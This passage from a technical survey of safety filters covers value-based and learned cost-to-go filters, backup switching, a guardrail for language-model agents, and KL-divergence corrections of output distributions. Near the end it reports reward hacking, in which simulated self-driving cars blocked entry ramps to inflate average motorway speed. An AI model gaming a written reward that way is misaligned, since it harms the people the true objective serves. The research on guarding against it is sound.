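Computing values that account for every future constraint is expensive, and the designer may have to repeat the work when a constraint changes. Alipour Shahraki and Lessard (2026), in *Constrained Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems*, accept a less accurate value function to avoid this. They first compute an approximate function V(x), the expected future cost from state x without constraints. At each moment, the filter then chooses the command that minimises

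∇V(x)·g(x)u + uᵀRu

subject to the barrier condition and the actuators' limits. The first term is the command's effect on the rate at which the expected future cost changes. The second is the immediate cost of effort, with R a positive definite matrix.

Without constraints, the best command is û = −½R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V(x). Completing the square turns the objective into a weighted squared action distance from û, (u − û)ᵀR(u − û), plus a constant. The filter is therefore a weighted projection of û, with W = R. The value function determines û, but the effort penalty alone determines the weights. If û is allowed, it passes unchanged. The objective has no term for a command proposed by any other controller, so the filter is minimally invasive only relative to its own value function's policy.

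Alipour Shahraki and Lessard tested the method on a simulated spacecraft turning to a new orientation. They set R to the identity, so the filter measured corrections to û by Euclidean distance. The table compares the total costs of the filter, a plan optimised in advance with full knowledge of the constraints, and the better of two controllers that steer by a hand-designed measure of distance to the goal.

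| Constraint | Advance plan | Value-based filter | Better of the two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the momentum of the reaction wheels | 3.221 | 3.225 | 3.476 |
| Keep a sensor 15 degrees away from a bright object | 3.377 | 3.984 | 4.063 |

The filter's cost was within about 0.1% of the advance plan's with the momentum limit, but 18% higher with the pointing constraint. The advance plan starts to turn away from the bright object before the barrier condition takes effect, while the filter follows the unconstrained policy until then. The same difference appeared at the drone's second pillar. Part of the gap may come from the barrier's settings, which Alipour Shahraki and Lessard did not optimise.

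In *HJB Based Optimal Safe Control Using Control Barrier Functions*, Almubarak, Theodorou and Sadegh (2021) take the more computationally demanding approach of including the barrier condition in the equation that defines the value function. They also identify cases in which, while the barrier is active, the optimal safe controller makes the same correction as the smallest-change filter. The simplest case is a system with one input, because only one command lies exactly on the limit.

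### Whose reward, and how accurate a Q?

Value loss depends on a reward that somebody has to choose. One task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) is to run a building's battery and heat pump. The reward subtracts the electricity bill and the square of the difference, in degrees, between the indoor temperature and a set point. A room two degrees too cold therefore counts as much as four units of money. A landlord who pays the bill and a tenant who feels the cold could reasonably want to weigh temperature against money differently, and so want different corrections.

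A wrong estimate of Q can be worse than no estimate. If the designer of the two-speed robot believes that forward changes lose more value and sets W = diag(4, 1), the filter makes the correction (−0.2, +0.8). Under the true Q, with its peak at the proposal, this loses 1.3, twice as much as the Euclidean correction, which uses no information about the task. Value loss is the better measure only if the estimate of Q gets at least the relative losses roughly right.

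Learned Q-functions are least reliable for actions that are rare in the training data. Maximising Q over the allowed set requires accurate values for all allowed actions, including ones the nominal policy never takes, and the search tends to pick actions whose value the program has overestimated. Lin and Xu's method instead needs an accurate curvature of Q at the proposal. When the filter has to act, the proposal is a forbidden action, so a program that has only taken safe actions has no data on it. Lin and Xu could learn from the nominal controller's own flights in simulation, but such flights would be dangerous on a real machine.

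They also add penalties during training that push the learned Q towards strong, slowly changing curvature. This makes the weights well behaved, but their bound for the learned filter also assumes that the true Q is smooth, which the penalties can't ensure. If the learned Hessian is wrong by at most ρ, with ρ below μ², the bound gains a further term, G√(2ρ)D/μ², where G is the steepest slope of the true Q in the region. This term is very conservative. For the two-speed robot with ρ = 0.1, it allows an extra loss of 1.12, but a filter that used weights of 1.1 and 3.9 instead of 1 and 4 would lose only 0.001 more than the best correction.

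The amount of computation a search needs depends on the number of inputs. Trying ten settings for each of a quadrotor's four rotors means comparing 10,000 actions, but the same grid for a humanoid with 29 joints has 10²⁹ points. Practical methods sample actions or gradually improve a starting guess, and may miss the best action. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to action-distance filters whose constraint is a learned, non-linear function. In their tests, sampling 1,025 actions and taking the nearest acceptable one was 18 times slower than using their trained filter network. Sampling was also less safe in the simulated driving task Car-Circle, where 96.9% of runs were free of violations, compared with 100% for the network.

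### Training the policy behind the filter

Zhang and colleagues address short-sighted corrections by keeping action distance as the measure and training the policy with the filter in place, rewarding it for what the robot actually does. They prove that the best return achievable through a perfect filter equals the best return of any safe policy. A perfect filter always keeps the system in states from which it can stay safe, and changes only actions that would take it out of those states. It therefore leaves the best safe policy's actions unchanged, whatever distance it minimises.

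This is a serious argument against using value loss at all when the designer can retrain the policy. It assumes a perfect filter and training that finds the best policy, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments show a large benefit even with an approximate filter. In Car-Circle, the average return was 19.2 when the policy was trained with the filter in place and 9.0 when it was not. In a simpler task, where a vehicle must brake before leaving a safe interval, the returns were −220.6 and −230.5 respectively, and the best possible controller scored −219.4.

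Training behind a projection introduces a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, in which the filter maps many proposals to the same executed action. With equal weights, the two-speed filter turns (2, 0), (2.5, −0.5) and (3, −1) all into (1.5, 0.5). The robot acts the same way and earns the same reward in each case, so the program can't learn which proposal was closer to being safe.

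The filter's effect on learning can be calculated from the slope of Q. With the peak of Q back at (2, 0), the slope at the executed command, (1.5, 0.5), is (0.5, −2). Only its component along the limit, (−0.75, −0.75), can change what the robot does. The other component, (1.25, −1.25), points straight out of the allowed set, and the filter cancels any movement of the proposal in that direction. Gros and colleagues derive a matrix that removes the cancelled component from the learning signal. Without this matrix, the signal is generally biased, and here it would push the proposals further and further outside the allowed set.

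With the matrix, learning moves the proposal along the limit until it reaches (1.7, −0.3). The Euclidean filter changes this to (1.2, 0.2), the allowed command with the highest Q. The policy has learned to compensate for the filter's crude distance measure, but it still proposes a forbidden command every time, and the reward does not discourage this. At a corner, where two limits meet and fix both speeds, there may be no learning signal.

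When a policy chooses actions at random, the correction moves many proposals to the same points on the edge of the allowed set, so the executed actions have no ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues solve this by combining the probability of the original proposal with the value of the executed action. Zhang and colleagues follow the same pattern in training.

Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training a program with a projection filter. The program can treat the filter as part of the environment and learn its effects from experience, or treat it as part of the policy and calculate how each executed action depends on the proposal. Both methods have the same best achievable return, but aliasing affects their learning differently. When the filter is part of the environment, a perfectly learned Q is flat in the cancelled direction, though errors in the learned Q can accidentally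 help by giving the program a slope to follow. When the filter is part of the policy, the calculation always removes that direction.

They tested three remedies. When the filter was part of the environment, they subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. When the filter was part of the policy, they either added that squared distance to the training loss or trained a second network to predict future penalties. The table gives average returns for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. Higher returns are better, and each remedy's figure is its best result across four penalty strengths.

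| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Stabilising a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigating past obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Running a building's energy system | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

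Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse in three of the four tasks, as expected from the analysis. Both remedies improved it in every task. Choosing the best of four strengths makes the remedies look somewhat better than they are, and returns varied a lot between runs. Even so, in Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests, at least one of the improved versions always matched or beat the penalised filter in the environment. The distance loss can only pull proposals to the edge of the allowed set, while the penalty network can move them inside. That explains why the distance loss did better in the navigation task, where the best safe actions usually lie on the edge. Calculating the filter's effect made training about 4 to 12 times slower.

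Aliasing can also greatly reduce the performance of policies that choose actions at random. In the pendulum task, such a policy scored −177 without a remedy and −25 with the best reward penalty. Markgraf and colleagues prove that moving the filter from one arrangement to the other does not change learning for the algorithm they used.

The penalties bring action distance back into the objective and can reduce task value. In the quadrotor task, the strongest penalty cut the average number of interventions from 194 to 46 and improved the return. In the building task, a medium-strength penalty eliminated interventions, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1.

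## Adding up corrections over a whole episode

Suppose a drone is flying down a corridor and will reach a pillar in ten seconds. By then it has to be 1 metre to the side, but its controller never proposes any sideways speed. The drone can move sideways at up to 1 metre per second, so it could fly straight for nine seconds and still avoid the pillar. A filter that makes the smallest correction needed each second therefore changes nothing for nine seconds, then has to add 1 metre per second in the last one. A filter that planned ahead could add 0.1 metres per second for all ten seconds.

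Which plan corrects less depends on how the designer totals the corrections:

| Total | One change of 1 | Ten changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sum of sizes | 1 | 1 |
| Number of interventions | 1 | 10 |

The sum of squares applies the objective of the one-step quadratic programme to the whole flight. By this measure, making the smallest correction at every step gives a total ten times as large as necessary. The sum of squares suits cases where one sudden change does more harm than many slight ones, such as a jolt to a passenger. The sum of sizes better reflects how much fuel a thruster burns. The count makes sense if each intervention is equally disruptive whatever its size, for example because the system has to alert a person.

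A barrier condition would usually make the filter act earlier, at a time that depends on γ, but the one-step objective does not favour a small correction now that would prevent a large one later.

### The cost-to-go of corrections

Let κ(x) be the command that the nominal controller proposes in state x. The cumulative correction cost of an episode is

J = Σ ‖u_k − κ(x_k)‖²,

summed over all its steps. The optimal cost-to-go, V*(x), is the smallest cumulative cost that any sequence of allowed commands can achieve from state x onwards. In the corridor, a drone with n seconds left and s metres still to move does best to spread the movement evenly, so V* = n(s/n)² = s²/n.

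The cost-to-go shows when it is worth changing an allowed command. If the command u leads to the state x′, the quantity

r(x,u) = ‖u − κ(x)‖² + V*(x′) − V*(x)

is the amount that u adds to the smallest achievable total. Control theorists call it the Bellman residual. It is zero for the best command and positive for any worse one. At the start of the corridor, V* is 0.1. Flying straight costs nothing at first but leaves 1 metre to cover in nine seconds, so V* rises to 1/9 and the residual is about 0.011. Moving sideways at 0.1 metres per second costs 0.01 and lowers V* to 0.09, which gives a residual of zero.

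Early corrections don't always reduce the total, because the controller may counteract them. Suppose the controller steers back toward the centre line, and its proposed action each second would undo half of the drone's offset. The best possible total then rises from 0.1 to 0.75. If the proposed action would undo the whole offset, the best plan is to wait, and the total is 1. The cost-to-go therefore depends on the controller, and a designer who replaces the controller has to recalculate it.

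### A filter with a learned cost-to-go

Computing V* exactly means solving a long planning problem for every state. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, instead train a neural network, W, to approximate it. At each step, their filter chooses a command u and a slack δ that

minimise ½‖u − κ(x)‖² + (λ/2)δ²

subject to three conditions: u satisfies the barrier condition, δ ≥ 0, and

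‖u − κ(x)‖² + W(x′) − W(x) ≤ η + δ.

The left side of the last condition is the Bellman residual with W in place of V*. A residual of up to η incurs no penalty. The residual can exceed η by any amount, but the excess incurs a penalty set by λ. If the ordinary smallest correction has a residual of at most η, the filter returns that correction.

Safety doesn't depend on the accuracy of W, because only the residual condition has slack. A large enough δ satisfies that condition whatever W predicts, so the filter has a solution whenever the ordinary barrier filter has one. The command it selects always meets the barrier condition, so the system stays safe by the same step-by-step argument as for any other objective. A badly trained network can still make the drone swerve unnecessarily.

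A simpler design would choose the allowed command that minimises the present cost plus W(x′). With a perfect W, this would achieve the optimal total, which the relaxed version generally does not. In the corridor, with λ = 20, η = 0 and the exact cost-to-go, the relaxed filter starts by moving the drone at only 0.02 metres per second and ends with a total of about 0.21, which is much better than 1 but twice the optimum.

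The argument for the relaxed version is that errors in W add less to its bound. If W is wrong by at most ε, the simpler design's guarantee allows an extra cost of 2ε at every step. Autenrieb and colleagues prove a bound for their filter that includes 2ε only once, but it also includes the total slack and Nη, where N is the number of steps. Nothing limits the total slack in advance. They acknowledge that neither design is always better, and they did not include the simpler one in their experiments.

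### The drone test

Autenrieb and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles to a goal about 14 metres away. Each flight lasted 90 steps of 0.15 seconds, and the quantity to minimize was the sum of squared changes to the commanded acceleration. They trained the network on flights from 800 starting states, used 40 others to choose λ and η, and tested the filter on 100 more.

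They compared it with the ordinary barrier filter, Alipour Shahraki and Lessard's value-based filter (H-CBF-QP), and a filter that plans the next 15 commands at every step to minimise their total correction cost.

| Filter | Mean total cost | Mean time per step (ms) | Longest time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 | 6.97 |
| H-CBF-QP | 188.8 | 0.50 | 10.78 |
| Learned cost-to-go | 101.3 | 3.31 | 37.69 |
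| 15-step prediction | 83.8 | 24.97 | 81.32 |

The learned filter halved the ordinary filter's total correction, and its total was lower than those of both one-step filters from all 100 starts. Two more networks, trained from different random initialisations, reduced the total by 50.6% and 49.2%. All four filters kept the drone safe and brought it to the goal every time. H-CBF-QP's high total is expected, since it isn't designed to stay close to this controller.

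One flight, which started from rest, shows how the learned filter reduced the total correction. The first proposed command was allowed, so the ordinary filter left it unchanged, although its learned residual was 2.04. The learned filter made a correction measuring 0.72, which lowered the predicted total of later corrections by about as much. Over the whole flight, corrections totalled 93.6 with the learned filter, 218.0 with the ordinary filter, 85.5 with 15-step prediction and 74.4 with the best solution found offline. The drone also stayed at least 22 centimetres from the obstacles with the learned filter, but came within 6 centimetres with the ordinary filter.

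The evidence for learning a cost-to-go instead of planning online is weaker. Planning gave a lower average cost, and its slowest step took 81 of the 150 milliseconds available. The learned filter's speed would matter on a slower processor or with a shorter time step. All the flights used the same two obstacles in the same places, so the results don't show whether the network would work in a different layout. The drone model was also simplified, and assumed that the rotors deliver the commanded thrust perfectly.

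### Predictive filters

Earlier filters also planned ahead, but many planned only for safety. A model predictive safety filter looks for a sequence of commands that ends in a region known to be safe. It applies the first command and plans again at the next step. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that the standard objective counts only the change to the first command. The filter therefore lets the system run up to the boundary, corrects it sharply, and lets it run up again. Their version adds up the predicted changes over the next M steps and gives later changes less weight.

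They tested it on a small real drone whose controller kept commanding it to fly beyond a position limit. Increasing the horizon M from 1 to 10 cut the average oscillation near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The largest correction fell from 0.46 to 0.30 metres (the commands were target positions), and the overall magnitude (the square root of the sum of squares) fell from 2.96 to 2.03. But the number of corrected steps rose from 76 to 194 out of 497. Whether the longer horizon made the filter less invasive therefore depends on whether we measure the size of the corrections or count them.

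The count also depends on a threshold. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, for example, ignored corrections smaller than 10% of the applied command. Without a threshold, a change too small to notice would count as much as a complete override.

Their method has to predict the nominal controller's proposals over the next M steps, so it runs the controller in simulation. They note that this rules out human operators, because a filter can't query a person about commands they haven't given yet. A learned cost-to-go has a similar difficulty, since it assumes a fixed rule maps each state to a proposal.

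### Switching to a backup policy

If only the number of interventions matters and not their size, a filter may as well hand control to a backup policy such as braking to a stop. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares such filters by the set of states in which they leave the nominal controller alone. Model predictive shielding checks whether the system could follow the controller for one more time step and then reach safety under the backup policy. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. A method called gatekeeper looks for the longest time the system could follow the controller before switching to the backup and still reach safety.

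The difference matters when switching to the backup would be dangerous in the near future but safe later. Suppose a car is about to cross a railway line and the backup is to brake. If the car drove on for one more step and then braked, it would stop on the track, so model predictive shielding makes it brake at once. Gatekeeper finds that the car could cross and brake on the far side, so it lets the car continue. Kim, Menon and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does.

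A switching filter can intervene rarely and still cause the task to fail. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) compares a switching filter with one that makes the smallest change, on a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Both filters used a learned safety score based on camera images. The table gives percentages of 60 attempts, 20 from each of three starting arrangements.

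| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switching | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Smallest change | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Switching prevented every spill but completed no more lifts than using no filter. The smallest-change filter removed the unsafe part of each movement and let the arm continue, but in one arrangement the arm still stalled in 60% of attempts. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter's corrections sometimes moved the arm into positions unlike those in the controller's training data. Action distance doesn't measure this, because each correction can be small even when the resulting state is unfamiliar to the controller.

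The advantage also depended on the safety score. With a score trained as a plain classifier of safe and failed states, the smallest-change filter succeeded in only 38% of attempts. A classifier's score stays almost flat until failure is close, so the filter can't use it to identify slightly safer actions. In a separate driving simulation with the smoother score, both kinds of filter avoided every collision. The average override was 2.0 for the switching filter and 1.1 for the smallest-change filter, on a steering scale from −2 to 2. These averages cover only the steps at which a filter intervened, so they don't show which filter had the smaller total override.

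Switching can also make a robot jitter, and choosing the nearest safe action doesn't always prevent this. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, the nominal controllers followed fixed plans, so a blocked robot tended to jitter in front of the obstacle and never finish. In the table-wiping task, a filter given the objects' exact positions intervened at only 19% of steps, but the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 9%. The collision rate fell from 84% to 48%.

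A designer can use both methods. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), advanced driverless cars typically make small corrections to local deviations and switch to a backup when no correction satisfies the constraints.

### A guarantee about overrides

A switching filter should override the controller only when it has to. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) make this requirement precise in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*. Their filter predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to and samples N possible command sequences from there. If at least one is safe, the filter accepts the proposed command and stores the safest sequence as a backup. If none is safe, it rejects the command and follows the backup it stored earlier.

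They prove that if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then, with probability at least 1 − β, an override means that a newly sampled sequence would have had at most a probability ε of being safe. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the filter needs 757 samples. The reasoning is simple: if more than a tenth of sequences were safe, 757 draws would almost certainly include one.

This does not limit how often the filter overrides the controller. It also allows an override when a safe sequence exists but the sampling method seldom finds it. Park and colleagues tested two sampling methods on a grid of robot positions among obstacles. With 757 samples, the filter intervened at 4,672 positions when the samples covered several separate routes, and at 5,730 when they clustered around one. Both versions had the same guarantee, but in a test drive the clustered version got stuck before reaching its goal. Using ten times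 as many samples reduced interventions by less than 3% with either method, so the placement of the samples mattered far more than their number.

They also applied the filter to simulated cars at a junction without traffic lights. With five cars, the nominal controller caused collisions in 15 of 100 cases. The filter prevented every collision, but it intervened in 38 cases, so at least 23 of those would have ended safely without it.

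### Recovery policies for language-model agents

Pandya and colleagues apply switching to agents built on language models. Their guardrail is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of whole episodes. It learns to estimate whether failure can still be avoided after a proposed action, and to choose another action if it can't.

In the main test, an agent steered a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. When the guardrail's recovery policy did all the driving, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5, a 2025 model run with minimal reasoning, and 85.2% for a policy with direct access to the car's position. The guardrail was overconfident, flagging only 56% of the proposals from which its recovery policy then failed to save the car. A filter with this fault intervenes less often, so it looks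 less invasive if one only counts interventions.

The guardrail gave the highest success rate when used as a filter on each of three other language models. An alternative guardrail that stopped the run when it detected danger had fewer failures, but no more successes than the unfiltered agents, and a real car can't avoid a crash by ending a simulation. Adding a recovery policy to this alternative helped little, even when the policy could drive well by itself. Its monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often detected the danger too late to avoid one.

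In another test, the guardrail could only advise a driver, played by a language model. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, and it intervened at 62% of steps. Pandya and colleagues argue that a high intervention rate isn't necessarily bad, since a weak driver needs frequent correction. They gave the guardrail the correct steering action in this test, so the result measures how well it persuaded the driver.

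The shopping test had a smaller sample of eight starting carts. An agent had to bring each cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. The guardrail succeeded with seven carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The best of the small untrained models succeeded with five.

One of the carts shows why a filter has to look ahead. It held seven items costing $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. An unfiltered agent first removed the items at $68.50 and $23.95, and could still have met the budget. It then removed the $14.47 item, which made the budget impossible to meet, because with two removals left, the cheapest pair it could keep would cost $50.99.

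The guardrail met the budget by keeping the items at $23.95 and $16.99. Three other pairs would also have met it. All four pairs require five removals, so counting interventions can't rank them. If closeness to the user's original cart is measured by the value kept, the best pair is $34.00 and $14.47. The guardrail's training didn't favor that pair, because it rewarded only staying within the budget.

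## KL divergence between the original and the corrected distribution

When a policy chooses at random, making the smallest change to each output can still turn a rare output into the usual one, as happened with "walnuts" in the recipe example. This would be a serious fault in a security robot that varies its patrol route each night so that intruders can't predict it. To avoid this kind of shift, a filter has to compare the whole distribution of outputs before and after correction.

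The usual measure is KL divergence. For a nominal distribution p and a corrected distribution q,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)),

where the sum runs over the outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. This follows from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which gives

−KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)) ≤ Σ q(y)(p(y)/q(y) − 1) ≤ 0,

with equality only if the two distributions are the same.

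### Why a ban leads to conditioning

Let P be the total probability that the nominal policy gives to allowed outputs. Conditioning on the allowed set means dropping the forbidden outputs and dividing the rest by P, which gives p_A(y) = p(y)/P. Any q that obeys the ban puts all its probability on allowed outputs, where p(y) = P·p_A(y). Therefore

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_A) − ln P.

The second term is the same for every q that obeys the ban, and the first is zero only if q = p_A. So the conditioned distribution is the unique minimiser, and its KL divergence from the original is −ln P. Miyaoka and Inoue reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) derives the textbook formula for conditional probability by minimising KL divergence subject to an event having probability one.

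In the recipe example, the allowed words have a total probability of 0.4, so banning "peanuts" produces a divergence of −ln 0.4 = 0.92 nats. If a reply passes a filter with probability P, redrawing until one passes takes 1/P draws on average, or 2.5 here. If only one reply in a thousand satisfies a rule, the divergence is 6.9 nats and the filter needs 1,000 draws on average. The divergence in nats is always the natural logarithm of the average number of draws. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) calls this divergence the "projection tax" of a grammar rule and uses it to bound the rule's effect on a model's expected score.

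### Other distances under a ban

The order of the arguments matters. KL(p‖q) averages ln(p/q) over outputs drawn from the nominal policy p. If the policy sometimes produces a banned output y, then p(y) > 0 and q(y) = 0, which makes that output's term infinite. Every distribution that satisfies the ban is then infinitely far from p, so KL(p‖q) can't be used to rank them.

Both versions belong to a family called f-divergences. Each member has a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and

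D_f(q‖p) = Σ p(y) f(q(y)/p(y)).

Setting f(t) = t ln t gives KL(q‖p), setting f(t) = −ln t gives KL(p‖q), and setting f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, Σ (q(y) − p(y))²/p(y).

Under a ban, the forbidden outputs contribute (1 − P)f(0) whatever the filter does with the rest. *Unnormalized Measures in Information Theory* (2022) defines f(0) as the limit of f at zero, and the divergence can stay finite only if this limit is finite. For the allowed outputs, Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Taking the average with weights p(y)/P gives

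Σ p(y) f(q(y)/p(y)) ≥ P·f(1/P), summed over allowed y.

Conditioning the original distribution p on the allowed outputs multiplies each of their probabilities by the same factor, 1/P, where P is their total probability under p, so it reaches the minimum f-divergence possible under the ban. If f is strictly convex, no other correction reaches it. When the constraint is a ban, KL(q‖p), chi-squared and every other strictly convex f-divergence with finite f(0) therefore give the same correction, although the divergences have different values. The chi-squared divergence is 1/P − 1, which is the average number of draws from p rejected before an allowed one appears.

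Total variation is the f-divergence with f(t) = ½|t − 1|. This function is convex but piecewise linear, and conditioning is one of many minimisers. The filter has to move the forbidden probability, 1 − P, to allowed outputs, and the total variation is the same whichever allowed outputs receive it, so any rule that leaves allowed outputs unchanged is equally good.

Squared difference, Σ (q(y) − p(y))², isn't an f-divergence, and minimizing it gives a different correction, which adds the same amount to every allowed output regardless of how likely the output was. The table compares four corrections of the recipe assistant, which originally gave "cashews" a probability of 0.24, "sesame" 0.12 and "walnuts" 0.04.

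| Correction | Cashews, sesame, walnuts | KL(q‖p) | Total variation | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the allowed words | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Replace "peanuts" by the nearest spelling | 0.24, 0.12, 0.64 | 1.77 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Always write "cashews" | 1, 0, 0 | 1.43 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Add equal amounts | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, adding equal amounts to the remaining tokens would spread the forbidden probability almost entirely over tokens that make no sense in the sentence. *Update of prior probabilities by minimal divergence* (2019) finds a milder form of this effect when the total probability of each group of outcomes is fixed. In that case, minimising a squared difference gives a more evenly spread distribution than minimising the Hellinger distance, whose square is an f-divergence.

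Conversely, *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (2026) proves that a rule that minimises a sum of separate contributions from each outcome is compatible with conditioning only if it minimises an f-divergence, and that every rule minimising an f-divergence is compatible. A designer choosing among these rules who wants conditioning therefore has no reason to consider anything other than an f-divergence.

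### Limits on an average score

Some constraints limit an average score instead of banning outputs. Suppose a company's assistant writes polite, curt and insulting replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The company scores these replies 0, 1 and 2, so the average is 0.7. It wants the average to be at most 0.2.

Let c(y) be the score and b the limit. For a number λ ≥ 0, define the exponentially tilted distribution

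q_λ(y) = p(y)e^(−λc(y))/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any q,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_λ) − λE_q[c] − ln Z,

where E_q[c] is the average score under q. If q respects the limit, E_q[c] is at most b, so its divergence is at least −λb − ln Z. Choose λ so that the average score of q_λ is exactly b. Then q_λ reaches this lower bound, and it is the closest distribution that respects the limit. For the company, λ is about 1.24, so each extra point of rudeness cuts a reply's relative probability by 71%.

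Other divergences reduce the probabilities differently. Minimising chi-squared multiplies each probability by a weight that falls linearly as the score rises, until the weight reaches zero. Minimising KL(p‖q), which is finite here because no output is banned, divides each probability by a number that rises linearly with the score.

| Measure | Polite | Curt | Insulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
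| KL(q‖p) | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Chi-squared | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| KL(p‖q) | 84.3% | 11.4% | 4.3% |

All three corrections have an average score of 0.2. Chi-squared eliminates the insults but leaves more curt replies than the others, while KL(p‖q) leaves the most insults and the fewest curt replies. A company that can't tolerate any insults should ban them outright, because chi-squared removes them all at a limit of 0.2 but would leave 3.0% at 0.3.

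Strictly convex f-divergences can disagree only when the score has at least three possible values. If a rule has to hold at least 95% of the time, Jensen's inequality applies separately to the allowed and forbidden outputs, so these divergences all give the same correction, which keeps the proportions within each group and changes only the split between the groups. Miyaoka and Inoue mention this kind of relaxation for text. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) studies the same problem for beliefs and finds that a basic distance between probabilities is too coarse to single out one update, while KL divergence selects the one that keeps these proportions.

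*A definition of conditional probability distribution with non-stochastic information* (2011) gives one argument for KL divergence in the graded case. It studies information that takes the form of a loss instead of an observed event, and proves that among the divergences it considers, only KL gives coherent updates. In practice, a designer can penalise rudeness and length in either order, or both at once, and get the same result, because the exponential factors multiply. The linear weights of chi-squared don't combine this way.

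### Training a model to match the corrected distribution

Redrawing takes many attempts when P is small, so a developer may prefer to train the model to produce allowed outputs directly. A common method is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each allowed output and a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best policy under this objective is the tilted distribution with λ = 1/β. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that this policy approaches the conditioned distribution as β falls to zero. With P = 0.4, the policy produces forbidden outputs 36% of the time if β = 1, and 0.007% of the time if β = 0.1.

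A trained network only approximates its target, so the developer has to choose how to measure the remaining error. If π is the network's distribution and t is the target, KL(π‖t) is infinite when the network gives any probability to forbidden outputs, while KL(t‖π) is typically finite. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of measures with a parameter α, which runs from KL(t‖π) at α = 0 to KL(π‖t) at α = 1. In one of their examples, the target gives two allowed outputs a probability of 0.5 each and a forbidden third output zero. One network spreads its probability almost evenly, giving 0.34 to the forbidden output. Another gives the forbidden output only 0.1 but splits the rest into 0.8 and 0.1. The first network is closer to the target at α = 0 (a divergence of 0.42 against 0.57), but the second is closer at α = 0.5 (0.58 against 0.75).

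They tested the effect on a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The table gives the percentage of theorems that the model proved in a single attempt, on average, and the percentage that it proved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
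| Reinforcement learning, strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Measures close to KL(π‖t) made the model more reliable but less varied. With α = 0.999, it proved fewer theorems in 256 attempts than it had before training, because it had almost stopped trying some unusual proofs that work. The gain at α = 0.25 was only two points, but the trade-off across the whole range is clear.

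### Comparing actions or comparing visited states

When a policy acts repeatedly, a designer can compare the original and corrected policies by their action probabilities in each state or by how often they reach each state. The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose the patrol robot has a 0.1% chance each minute of rolling through a one-way door into a yard, and a correction raises this to 1%. Averaged over 200 minutes, the KL divergence between the action distributions is only 0.006 nats per minute, but the chance that the robot ends up in the yard rises from 18% to 87%.

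*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this distinction to guard against reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward its designer wrote down but badly on what the designer wanted. In the paper's traffic simulation, the written reward was average speed. Self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Nobody has written down the true reward, so there is no allowed set to enforce, and the safeguard is to keep the policy close to a trusted base policy.

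They assume that the written reward, or proxy, has a correlation r with the true reward in the situations that the base policy visits. If the new policy visits only those situations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r)[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

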